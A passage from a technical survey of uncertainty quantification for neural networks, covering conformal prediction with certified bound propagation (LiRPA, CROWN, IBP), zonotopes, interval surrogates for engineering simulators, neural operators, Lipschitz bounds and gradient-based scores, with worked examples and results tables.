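The hidden ranges are the same for every direction, so each new direction requires only two more backward passes. Ten outputs have 90 pairwise sums and differences, which is practical for a small head. With an output for every pixel, as in the street photographs, the user is limited to a box or a few chosen directions. One way to choose them is to sample outputs from the ball and take the directions in which the samples vary most and least. The choice may depend on the test input, because every bound holds throughout the ball, so the polytope contains the exact image whichever directions are used.

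Fan and Sesia (2025), in *Interpretable Multivariate Conformal Prediction with Fast Transductive Standardization*, argue that joint intervals, which form a box, are often the most natural way to convey uncertainty to practitioners. The usual method calibrates each output separately with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of outputs. For ten outputs and 90% joint coverage, each interval then needs 99% coverage, which requires at least 99 calibration scores instead of the nine that are enough for 90%. Fan and Sesia object that this correction assumes the worst possible dependence between the outputs. Calibrating a single score, the largest error across all outputs, avoids the correction, but the noisiest output then determines the margin for every output. They therefore rescale the errors of each output first to make them comparable.

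A box around the image of a calibrated feature ball needs no Bonferroni correction. If the ball contains features that produce the true output vector, the image contains that vector, so all of the box's intervals hold at once.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of line segments:

{ c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₖgₖ : every λᵢ between −1 and 1 }

The vectors gᵢ are its generators. The exact image in the example is a zonotope with centre (7, 7) and generators (2, 2) and (0.25, −0.25). A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly to another zonotope, so zonotopes are convenient to propagate through a network.

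At an unstable ReLU, the method can use two parallel lines and treat the space between them as a new generator. In the example, r lies between 0.5v₁ and 0.5v₁ + 0.5, so

r = 0.5v₁ + 0.25 + 0.25e, with e between −1 and 1

Substituting this gives a zonotope with centre (6, 6) and generators (2, 2), (1, 1) and (0.25, −0.25). The same error e moves both outputs together, so the difference still lies in [−0.5, 0.5], but the sum now ranges from 6 to 18 and the area is 6 instead of 4. A single forward pass bounds all directions with the same relaxation, whereas the polytope can use different slopes for each direction. A zonotope also can't match the many images that are not symmetric about a centre.

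### Zono-conformal prediction

Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues (2025), in *Zono-Conformal Prediction*, use zonotopes as prediction sets without a feature ball or certified bounds. They place the uncertainty inside the network:

1. Add an uncertain variable uᵢ to every output and to a random selection of the biases in the hidden layers. With all of them at zero, the network is unchanged.
2. For an input x, compute the derivative dᵢ(x) of the outputs with respect to each uᵢ.
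3. Let uᵢ range from −sᵢ to sᵢ. To first order, the outputs then form a zonotope with centre f(x) and generators sᵢdᵢ(x).
4. Choose all the sizes sᵢ with one linear program, which makes the sets small while keeping every calibration output inside its own set.

The fourth step is linear because an output y lies in the set exactly when some numbers βᵢ satisfy |βᵢ| ≤ sᵢ and Σ βᵢdᵢ(x) = y − f(x). The derivatives with respect to hidden biases vary with x, so the size and shape of the set do too. Dropping the higher-order terms does no harm here because the calibration applies to the linearised set that the user receives, although it would make a verifier unsound.

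The volume of a zonotope is not a convex function of the sizes, so the program minimises a substitute. The standard substitute is the sum of the absolute values of all the generators' entries. Suppose two calibration errors are (1.0, 0.9) and (−0.8, −1.0). A box with half-widths of 1 contains both and has an area of 4. A zonotope with generators (0.9, 0.9), (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1) also contains both, and its area is 0.76. Yet the sum is 2 in each case, so minimising it would not favour the smaller set. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the sums are 2.83 for the box and 1.56 for the zonotope. Lützow and colleagues therefore add the sums for ten random rotations, and this reduced the volume to about two thirds in the best case.

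The method was tested on ten regression tasks with two to eight outputs, with 30 networks trained for each task. Its zonotopes were generally smaller than the boxes from coordinate-wise conformal prediction, with similar measured coverage. The reduction in size was large when the errors were correlated, as in forecasting a solar installation's power for each of the next four hours. On a blog dataset, the zonotopes were nearly boxes and reduced the size little.

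The resulting guarantee is weaker. If the program fits p sizes to n calibration points and discards none, the average miss rate is at most p/(n + 1). A typical two-output network in the experiments had 15 sizes, so guaranteeing 90% coverage requires 149 points, compared with nine for a single threshold. On a building-energy dataset with about 77 calibration points, Lützow and colleagues could guarantee only 75% coverage with 90% confidence, while the coordinate-wise method guaranteed 95%.

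*Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Garatti and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other shapes and lets the calibration discard outliers. For boxes, it proves that the resulting prediction sets always lie inside those of the coordinate-wise Bonferroni method. The Bonferroni method can waste its allowance of discards by discarding the same point once for each output in which it is extreme, whereas the new method always discards distinct points. For predicting a vehicle's position three seconds ahead, calibrating an ellipse's shape and size together on all 2,000 points gave an average area of 5.64, compared with 6.82 when the shape was fitted on half the points and the size on the other half.

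### Surrogates with interval inputs

In engineering, the ball or box often describes the input itself. A few laboratory tests may show only that a material's stiffness lies between two values, and the engineer wants the resulting range of stresses. If each simulation takes hours, the engineer can train a surrogate, a network that imitates the simulator, and search it for the smallest and largest values of each output. This still takes two searches per output, so bounding the stress at 100 points for 900 different input intervals would take 180,000 searches, each evaluating the network many times.

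Faza, Wauters and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared three ways to avoid the searches:

- The naive method trains an ordinary network that takes both ends of the input interval and predicts both ends of the output interval.
- Bound propagation uses auto_LiRPA to compute IBP or CROWN bounds and trains the network until these bounds match the known output intervals. A variant fits only their midpoints.
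- An interval neural network has an interval for every weight and computes with interval arithmetic throughout.

They used three test problems. The first was a noisy function of one variable, learned by a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. The second was a one-dimensional Poisson equation with a random forcing function, and the third was Darcy flow, the movement of fluid through a porous material, on a triangular domain with a notch. For the two equations they used DeepONets, which combine one subnetwork for the input function with another for the location. The table shows the results for the largest training sets, of 100, 500 and 750 intervals. Length is relative to the true interval, and "covered" is the average share of the true interval that the prediction overlaps:

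| Method | Function: length | Covered | Poisson: length | Covered | Darcy: length | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.01 | 91% | 1.02 | 89% | 1.04 | 80% |
| IBP | 0.93 | 81% | 2.07 | 69% | 1.56 | 93% |
| CROWN | 0.73 | 67% | 1.08 | 90% | 1.52 | 94% |
| Interval weights | 1.04 | 93% | 1.02 | 93% | 1.11 | 72% |
| IBP, midpoint | 2.87 | 99.8% | 12.55 | 100% | 1.85 | 97% |
| CROWN, midpoint | 0.56 | 55% | 2.17 | 97% | 1.85 | 98% |
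| Search on a surrogate | 0.45 | 45% | – | – | – | – |

No method was best on every problem. Interval weights did well on the first two problems but had the lowest coverage on Darcy flow. CROWN reached 94% coverage there, but its intervals were about 50% too long.

CROWN's 67% coverage on the simple function is consistent with soundness, because the bounds contain everything the trained network can produce, but the network differs from the function it approximates. Training to match the bounds can widen this difference, because it favors a network whose loose bounds happen to fit the data. The search on a surrogate covered even less, because its network had learned only the average response, while the true intervals included noise.

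The direct methods were much faster to use. On the simple function, the searches took 217 seconds, while the slowest direct method took 0.19. For the Poisson equation, Faza and colleagues did not run the searches but estimated a difference of about five orders of magnitude. The computing demands of IBP and CROWN differed mainly in training. With 500 intervals, the Poisson network took 84 seconds to train with IBP and 1,001 with CROWN, which also needed substantially more memory.

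Because most engineering datasets contain single simulations instead of intervals, Faza and colleagues also built training intervals by grouping nearby points and taking the smallest and largest values in each group. With these intervals, coverage on the simple function fell from 91% to 55% for the naive method and from 67% to 41% for CROWN.

### When the output is a function

A neural operator is a network that maps one function to another, for example the forces on a body to its displacement at every point. Software evaluates it on a grid, and an ordinary verifier bounds only the values at the grid points, so it can miss the effect of input changes between them. In *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators*, Hsiang, George and Anandkumar (2026) perturb an input function by a wave that is zero at all eight grid points and positive between them. The input values on the grid stay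 the same, but the output of the underlying operator rises by 0.1 everywhere.

The method bounds the output at every point of the domain for all input functions that stay between a given lower and upper function and whose slope never exceeds a given limit. IBP and CROWN work much as before, except that integrals replace sums over grid points. The method computes each integral numerically and adds a proven limit on the numerical error. A bound on the output's slope then extends the output bounds from the grid points to the points between them.

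For four small Fourier neural operators with one or two main layers, Hsiang and colleagues compared the certified width of the output with the width they found by sampling perturbed inputs:

| Equation | Method | Certified width ÷ sampled width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson, one dimension | IBP | 56.0 | 0.6 s |
| Poisson, one dimension | CROWN | 4.9 | 1,834 s |
| Helmholtz | IBP | 1.6 | 0.1 s |
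| Helmholtz | CROWN | 1.4 | 243 s |
| Poisson, two dimensions | IBP with linearisation | 7.5 | 10 s |
| Burgers (fluid flow) | IBP with linearisation | 4.9 | 121 s |

Sampling gives an inner approximation, so the true looseness is at most these ratios. CROWN was too computationally demanding for the last two operators, which have two-dimensional domains.

Hsiang and colleagues bounded the highest temperature that an eight-layer weather model with 572.5 million parameters forecasts anywhere in California six hours ahead. They fixed the input instead of allowing perturbations because the looseness of the bounds grows exponentially with depth. The computation took 3.6 hours on one graphics card and certified a maximum of 47.240 °C, with an uncertainty of 0.04 °C. This result is tight because they had to bound only the numerical error and the values between grid points. The input was a smooth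 function fitted to gridded weather data, and the certificate applies to that function.

### The surrogate's own error

A bound on a surrogate, however tight, limits only the surrogate's prediction, so the bound of 47.240 °C limits the forecast but not how hot California actually became. In another experiment, Hsiang and colleagues applied an operator 25 times in a row to predict a chaotic system and bounded the residual, the amount by which the prediction violates the governing equation. Around the tenth step, the residual jumped from about 10 to about 100,000, which meant the prediction no longer satisfied the equation, even though the certified bounds on the residual were accurate and stayed within 15% of each other.

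If the equation is known, a bound on the residual can sometimes be converted into a bound on the surrogate's error. For the Poisson equation on an interval of length 1, the error is at most the error at the ends of the interval plus one eighth of the largest residual. The certified bound was 0.0162, and the actual error was 0.0031. For the Helmholtz equation, which can strongly amplify small errors, the bound was 18 and the actual error was 0.0007. These bounds measure error against the equation's solution, and a real structure may not follow the equation exactly.

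Conformal calibration can supply the missing term from measurements. Suppose an engineer tests nine beams not used in training, and the surrogate's largest error in predicting their deflection is 0.8 mm. For a new beam with uncertain stiffness, LiRPA bounds the surrogate's output between 12.0 and 15.0 mm. The interval from 11.2 to 15.8 mm then contains the beam's real deflection with probability at least 90%, if the new beam is exchangeable with the tested ones and its stiffness lies in the stated range. This is the argument behind VRCP-I, with the beam's unknown stiffness in place of the clean input.

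This guarantee covers the deflection at the one stiffness the beam actually has. A designer may instead want an interval that contains the deflections for every stiffness in the range. For that, each calibration case must be a whole input interval with a known true output range [L, U]. If the surrogate method returns [l, u], the score is

max{ l − L, U − u }

This score is how far the computed interval falls short at its worse end. Widening a new interval by the calibrated quantile of these scores covers the entire true range with probability at least 90%. The computed interval need not be sound, so the correction also works for the naive method or a search that may have stopped early. The drawback is the computation needed to find at least nine true ranges with the full simulator. Faza and colleagues suggest refining propagated intervals by statistical calibration but leave it to future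 work.

With several outputs, the errors should be calibrated in the same directions as the bounds. If the surrogate overestimates a building's use by 0.6 in one year and 0.5 in the next, its error in the difference is 0.1. Allowing an error of 0.6 in each year separately would widen the range of the difference by 1.2 at each end and lose most of the benefit of the thin polytope. To calibrate by direction, the user can divide the error in each direction by its typical size, estimated on other data, and take the largest ratio as the score. The margin for each direction is then the calibrated quantile multiplied by that direction's typical error size. All the margins hold jointly without a Bonferroni correction.

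## Other ways to get the interval

Methods that need less computation than LiRPA can also turn a network's behaviour around a point into an output interval. On clean, exchangeable data, several of them keep the coverage guarantee without computing any bounds.

### Replacing the head with its tangent

Fast Feature CP, the method of Tang and colleagues, replaces the prediction head g with its tangent at the features v̂:

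g(v) ≈ g(v̂) + ∇g(v̂)·(v − v̂)

The nearest point at which this linear function equals y lies at a distance of |y − f(x)| / ‖∇g(v̂)‖. This distance is the score, so the method does not have to search for a surrogate feature. Calibration gives a threshold Q as usual, and the interval for a new input is

f(x) ± Q·‖∇g(v̂)‖

The five-building example used this score because its head was linear near each building's features. Fast Feature CP uses the same formula for every head and needs only one gradient computation per input.

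Coverage holds even though the tangent guarantees nothing about the head's outputs elsewhere in the ball. A score is at most Q exactly when the true output lies in the interval, because multiplying or dividing by the gradient's length converts one condition into the other. The gradient depends only on the trained network and the point itself, so the scores are exchangeable. The ranking argument therefore applies directly to the interval that the user receives, and a poor tangent affects only the interval's length. Feature CP calibrates the ball instead, so it needs a sound bound to extend the guarantee to the output.

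#### Zero gradients

The tangent interval can be too narrow, as the two-neuron head shows. With the centre at (−1, 0), z₁ and z₂ both equal −1, so both ReLUs are off and the gradient is zero. The tangent interval is then the single point 0 for any finite Q. But on the ball of radius 1 in the maximum norm, the output is 1 at (0, 1) and −1 at (0, −1), and the exact range is [−1, 1]. CROWN returns exactly this range.

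Fast Feature CP still has 90% coverage on average, but only because higher coverage on other inputs offsets the misses on inputs with a zero gradient. A calibration point with a zero gradient and a non-zero residual has an infinite score. If 5% of inputs are like this, their intervals almost always miss the true value, so the method has to cover about 94.7% of the others. If more than 10% are like this and the calibration set is large, Q is almost certainly infinite.

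Tang and colleagues warn that the gradient at a single point may be unstable, especially when it is zero, and suggest random smoothing as future work. A simpler fix is to add a small positive constant to the gradient's length in both the score and the interval. The guarantee holds for any such constant the user chooses before calibration.

#### Run times

Tang and colleagues timed the methods from the first score to the last interval on a desktop computer with one graphics card:

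| Data | Plain | Feature CP | Fast Feature CP | Speed-up over Feature CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community crime | 0.005 s | 4.98 s | 0.084 s | 59 times |
| Facebook comments 1 | 0.025 s | 5.98 s | 0.194 s | 31 times |
| Student achievement | 0.003 s | 3.58 s | 0.033 s | 108 times |
| Bike sharing | 0.007 s | 3.58 s | 0.053 s | 67 times |

The speed-up was about 50-fold across all eleven datasets. Tang and colleagues attribute Feature CP's slowness to LiRPA, but the timings also include the search for surrogate features, so they do not measure the bound computation alone. Feature CP took less than ten seconds per dataset, a delay that matters little for a one-off analysis but more for a system that predicts continuously.

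#### Lengths

For each dataset, the main comparison reports Fast Feature CP's interval length at the layer that gives the shortest intervals. The candidates include the last layer, where Tang and colleagues describe the method as equivalent to the plain one. The results for both Facebook datasets and the bike data come from that layer, so the tangent cannot explain why the intervals are shorter than those reported separately for the plain method. The difference probably comes from variation between training runs.

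A fairer comparison sets the best of the three earlier layers against the last one:

| Data | Best earlier layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Community crime | 1.838 | 2.037 |
| Facebook comments 1 | 1.597 | 1.472 |
| Facebook comments 2 | 2.077 | 1.425 |
| Medical spending 19 | 3.134 | 3.795 |
| Medical spending 20 | 3.268 | 3.817 |
| Medical spending 21 | 3.146 | 3.452 |
| Student achievement | 0.210 | 0.209 |
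| Protein structure | 2.042 | 1.822 |
| Blog comments | 2.741 | 3.058 |
| Bike sharing | 0.794 | 0.635 |

The tangent score shortened the intervals on five datasets and lengthened them on the other five, though only slightly on student achievement. It did better at a 95% target, which Tang and colleagues tried on three datasets. With the best split, the length fell from 4.60 to 2.48 on the first Facebook dataset, from 7.34 to 5.15 on medical spending 19, and from 7.88 to 5.36 on the blog data. Both comparisons make the method look better than it would in practice, because a user has to choose the layer before seeing the test results.

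The same idea works with conformalized quantile regression (CQR). The fast version divides the error at each end of the interval by the gradient of that end's quantile, takes the larger result as the score, and calibrates a single threshold. It therefore keeps the full 90% guarantee, unlike Feature CQR.

Boman (2026), in *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction*, independently compared the two feature scores on image classification, measuring the average number of classes in the prediction set over a range of error rates. The fast score gave smaller sets in six of eight comparisons, which covered four networks and two datasets, and sets at most 0.02 classes larger in the other two. This suggests that using the tangent as a score loses little. The results provide no evidence about LiRPA, because a classifier can test each class in turn and needs no output interval.

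### Lipschitz bounds

A network is L-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than L times the distance its input moves. The outputs for all inputs in a ball of radius r around x then lie between f(x) − L·r and f(x) + L·r. This interval is a sound outer approximation, and once L is known, computing it takes no more computation than an ordinary prediction.

Computing the smallest valid L is NP-hard, and the usual shortcut is to multiply the layers' constants. For the two-neuron head, each of the two linear layers has a constant of 2 in the maximum norm, so the product is 4. With the centre at (0.5, 0) and radius 1, this gives [−4, 4], twice the length of the exact range. The smallest valid L is 2, which gives the exact range, [−2, 2]. But the same L applies at every centre, so at (−1, 0) it also gives [−2, 2], although the exact range there is [−1, 1].

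Massena and colleagues train networks whose layers each have a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the Euclidean norm, which avoids the loose bound that comes from multiplying the constants of unconstrained layers. A perturbation of size ε then changes every score by at most a known amount, the same for all inputs. The two variants of Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction (VRCP), which widen the sets at test time or raise the calibration scores, therefore give the same result. In Massena and colleagues' timing test, the constrained layers lengthened training by 10 to 20%.

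They compared this approach with CROWN on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their robust prediction sets were smaller than VRCP's, and their certified limits on the coverage of plain sets under attack were less pessimistic. However, each method ran on its own network, and the one for CROWN had to be small enough for CROWN to handle. When they tried all the methods on one constrained network with 10.7 million parameters and ε = 0.03, CROWN ran out of memory:

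| Method | Coverage | Classes per set | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz bound | 92.8% | 1.89 | 10 s |
| Randomised smoothing, 1,024 samples | 94.6% | 2.30 | 2,615 s |
| CROWN | – | – | out of memory |

On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the Lipschitz sets contained 111 classes on average at ε = 0.02, while smoothing returned all 1,000.

All of these results concern classification. Regression is harder in one respect, because its outputs have fixed units. A classifier's label depends only on which score is largest, so shrinking all the scores by the same factor doesn't change the label. But if electricity use rises by 5 gigawatt-hours per unit of some input, a network with L = 1 cannot fit that trend, and the larger residuals lengthen the intervals. The user therefore has to allow an L at least as large as the slope of the steepest real trend.

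With such a network, robust regression is simple. If both quantile functions in CQR are 3-Lipschitz and ε is 0.1, each end of the interval moves out by 0.3. The ball has to be Euclidean, though, so covering a maximum-norm ball of radius ε requires a Euclidean ball of radius ε√d, as in randomised smoothing.

Using a single constant L for the whole head defeats the purpose of Feature CP, because every interval then has the same length, 2LQ, and is never shorter than the plain interval. Changing the head's output by the residual requires moving the features by at least the residual divided by L, so every exact feature score is at least that large. LQ is therefore at least the plain margin q.

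### Sampling the ball

Random sampling estimates the interval by evaluating the head at random points in the ball and taking the smallest and largest outputs. It needs no access to the weights, but the estimated interval lies inside the true one and can be far too short when the ball is high-dimensional.

When the head is linear in 64 features with equal weights and the ball is in the maximum norm, the output at a random point is the centre's output plus 64 random terms, which mostly cancel. The largest output among 1,000 random points is typically only 23% of the way from the centre's output to the true maximum, and a million points raise this to about 35%. If the residuals are normally distributed and the exact interval covers 90% of outputs, an interval 23% as long covers about 30%.

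Following the gradient works much better. On this linear head, one step that moves every feature to the favourable end of its range reaches the exact maximum. On a nonlinear head, several gradient searches from random starting points often come close, but there is no proof that the best value found is the maximum.

These searches are most useful for checking LiRPA, because they put an upper limit on the slack in a certified interval. A user could run this check on a few hundred held-out inputs. If the certified intervals are 5% longer than the ones the search finds, tighter bounds are not worth the computation. If the certified intervals are three times as long, either the bounds are loose or the search is weak, and running branch and bound on a few of the inputs can show which.

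### Calibrating the final interval

Fast Feature CP keeps its coverage because calibration is the last step. LiRPA intervals can keep theirs in the same way, and the ranking argument is enough to show this.

One option is the scaled score |y − f(x)| / σ(x), which *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Image Regression Models* (2026) applies to a model of fusion experiments. The bound stays valid even if the scale σ(x) is inaccurate, or is 1 for every input, because "the conformal quantile absorbs the scale" (*Conformal Candidate Certification for Offline Model-Based Optimization*, 2026).

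A certified width can therefore serve as the scale:

1. Fix a radius r before calibration, for example by tuning it on training data.
2. For each calibration point, use LiRPA to bound the head on the ball of radius r around its features. Let w(x) be half the length of the resulting interval.
3. Use |y − f(x)| / w(x) as the score and compute the threshold Q from these scores.
4. For a new input, return f(x) ± Q·w(x).

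If the bounds double every width, Q halves and the final intervals do not change, so looseness no longer causes over-coverage.

Uneven looseness still does harm. Suppose four calibration buildings have the following residuals and widths, and the target is 80%, so that Q is the largest score:

| Building | Residual | Exact half-width | All doubled | Two of them tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
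| B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 1.8 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| D | 2.4 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Threshold Q | | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Average final length | | 3.6 | 3.6 | 8.1 |

The last row gives the average for new buildings with the same half-widths. The plain method's intervals would all be 4.8 long. Exact or evenly loose widths give shorter intervals on average, while unevenly loose widths give much longer ones. Coverage is at least 80% in every case.

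Fast Feature CP is the limiting case of this method for a very small radius. The head is normally linear on a small enough ball, so the half-width is r times the length of the gradient. The factor r is the same for every input, so it cancels. With a larger radius, the half-width also depends on how the head behaves further away. For the two-neuron head at (−1, 0), the certified half-width is 0 up to a radius of 0.5 but reaches 1 at a radius of 1, so the interval no longer collapses to a point.

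#### Calibrating a family of intervals

The scaled interval is always symmetric about the prediction. Calibrating the radius instead, as suggested earlier for Feature CP, preserves the shape of the LiRPA intervals. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a score of the same form for classification, the smallest parameter value at which the set includes the label. Its method has the usual conformal guarantee.

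LiRPA intervals need not be nested, because CROWN's slope rule can switch a neuron's lower line from z to 0 as the radius grows, which may tighten one end of the interval. Suppose the bounds for one input are:

| Radius | LiRPA interval | Union so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | [6.0, 8.0] | [6.0, 8.0] |
| 2 | [5.2, 8.9] | [5.2, 8.9] |
| 3 | [5.4, 9.6] | [5.2, 9.6] |

A true output of 5.3 has a score of 2. If the calibrated radius is 3, this point counts as covered. The LiRPA interval at radius 3 leaves it out, but the union includes it. An output outside the union at the largest radius on the grid gets an infinite score.

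This method needs bounds at several radii for each calibration point, whereas the scaled version needs them at only one. Neither requires the bounds to be sound. A sampled interval would also have the right coverage after calibration, provided the random draws are independent and made the same way for every point. On clean, exchangeable data, LiRPA is therefore worth the computation only if its widths follow the size of the errors better than a scale that is faster to compute. The published lengths for Feature CP do not show whether they do, because its calibration ignored the slack in the final interval.

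### Recent methods with and without the certified step

Tailor, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence*, include a scale that needs no bounds on the head. It is √(1 + h), where

h = φᵀH⁻¹φ

Here φ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the network's weights, and the matrix H is the sum of φφᵀ over the training data plus a small multiple of the identity. The value of h is large when φ points in directions that the training data barely constrain. The scale is never below 1, so it cannot shrink toward zero as the tangent can.

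Inverting H takes time cubic in the number of weights, so for large networks Tailor and colleagues use approximations, one of which includes only the last layer. If that layer is linear, φ is the feature vector (with an extra 1 for the bias), and the scale measures how unusual the features are.

On six regression datasets, this scale changed the average length of split conformal intervals as follows:

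| Data | Plain, 90% | Scaled, 90% | Plain, 99% | Scaled, 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 2.55 | 2.27 | 10.02 | 7.22 |
| Boston housing | 10.64 | 10.30 | 36.27 | 24.71 |
| Energy | 1.94 | 1.91 | 3.77 | 3.61 |
| Bike sharing | 131.1 | 122.2 | 324.8 | 254.4 |
| Protein structure | 13.04 | 12.43 | 26.18 | 24.03 |
| Facebook comments 2 | 16.39 | 16.29 | 152.7 | 118.5 |

The reductions are between 1 and 11% at 90% coverage, but reach 32% at 99%. Measured coverage stayed close to the target throughout. Tailor and colleagues also propose a method that uses all the data for both training and calibration. Its intervals are often shorter, but it only approximates the retraining that the guarantee requires, and on the protein data it covered 87.5% of outputs instead of the target 90%.

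Other recent work keeps LiRPA. Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Based Feature Online Conformal Prediction for Time Series*, extend Feature CP to data that arrive in sequence and are not exchangeable. After each observation, their method adjusts the error rate αₜ that it uses for the next quantile:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − errₜ)

errₜ is 1 if the prediction set missed the output and 0 if it did not. A miss lowers αₜ and makes the next set larger, and a hit does the opposite. The long-run share of misses approaches α for any sequence of data. The method also gives more weight to past observations whose features resemble the current ones. Its intervals were up to 88% shorter than those of the ordinary online method.

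LiRPA again computes the final interval after calibration in feature space. Using more features lengthened these intervals, although it shortened those of the methods that calibrate in output space. Zhu and colleagues attribute the lengthening to irrelevant variation in the features and to errors in the search for surrogate features. Looser bounds on wider heads may also contribute, but the experiment does not separate these causes.

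Changing errₜ to record whether the LiRPA interval itself missed the output would remove the effect of slack on long-run coverage, because the same rule would then drive that interval's miss rate to α. This result requires only that the interval become infinite when αₜ falls below 0 and empty when αₜ rises above 1, and does not depend on soundness.

### Where calibration cannot replace a certified bound

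Calibration corrects errors that occur as often in the calibration data as in new data. But an attacker can choose inputs on which an approximation fails, so the approximation's average performance on clean data is weak evidence of how it performs under attack.

Fast Feature CP is easy to break in this way. If the two-neuron head is the whole network, with a clean input of (0.5, 0) and Q = 1, the interval in the maximum norm is [−2, 2]. Lowering the first input by 0.6 switches off both ReLUs, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. A certified half-width at radius 1 is a less fragile scale, but it also falls, from 2.75 to 1.9, and calibration on clean inputs does not account for the change.

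Protecting a scaled interval against an attack would require bounding both the prediction and the scale for every input the attacker could have started from. VRCP doesn't have to bound a scale because it uses CQR intervals, whose ends are network outputs plus or minus a constant. LiRPA or a Lipschitz constant can bound these outputs directly, but sampling cannot.

The same applies without an attacker when a designer needs limits on a surrogate's prediction that hold for every stiffness a beam might have. Calibration on typical beams cannot provide those limits, so the designer has to bound the surrogate over the whole range of stiffnesses.
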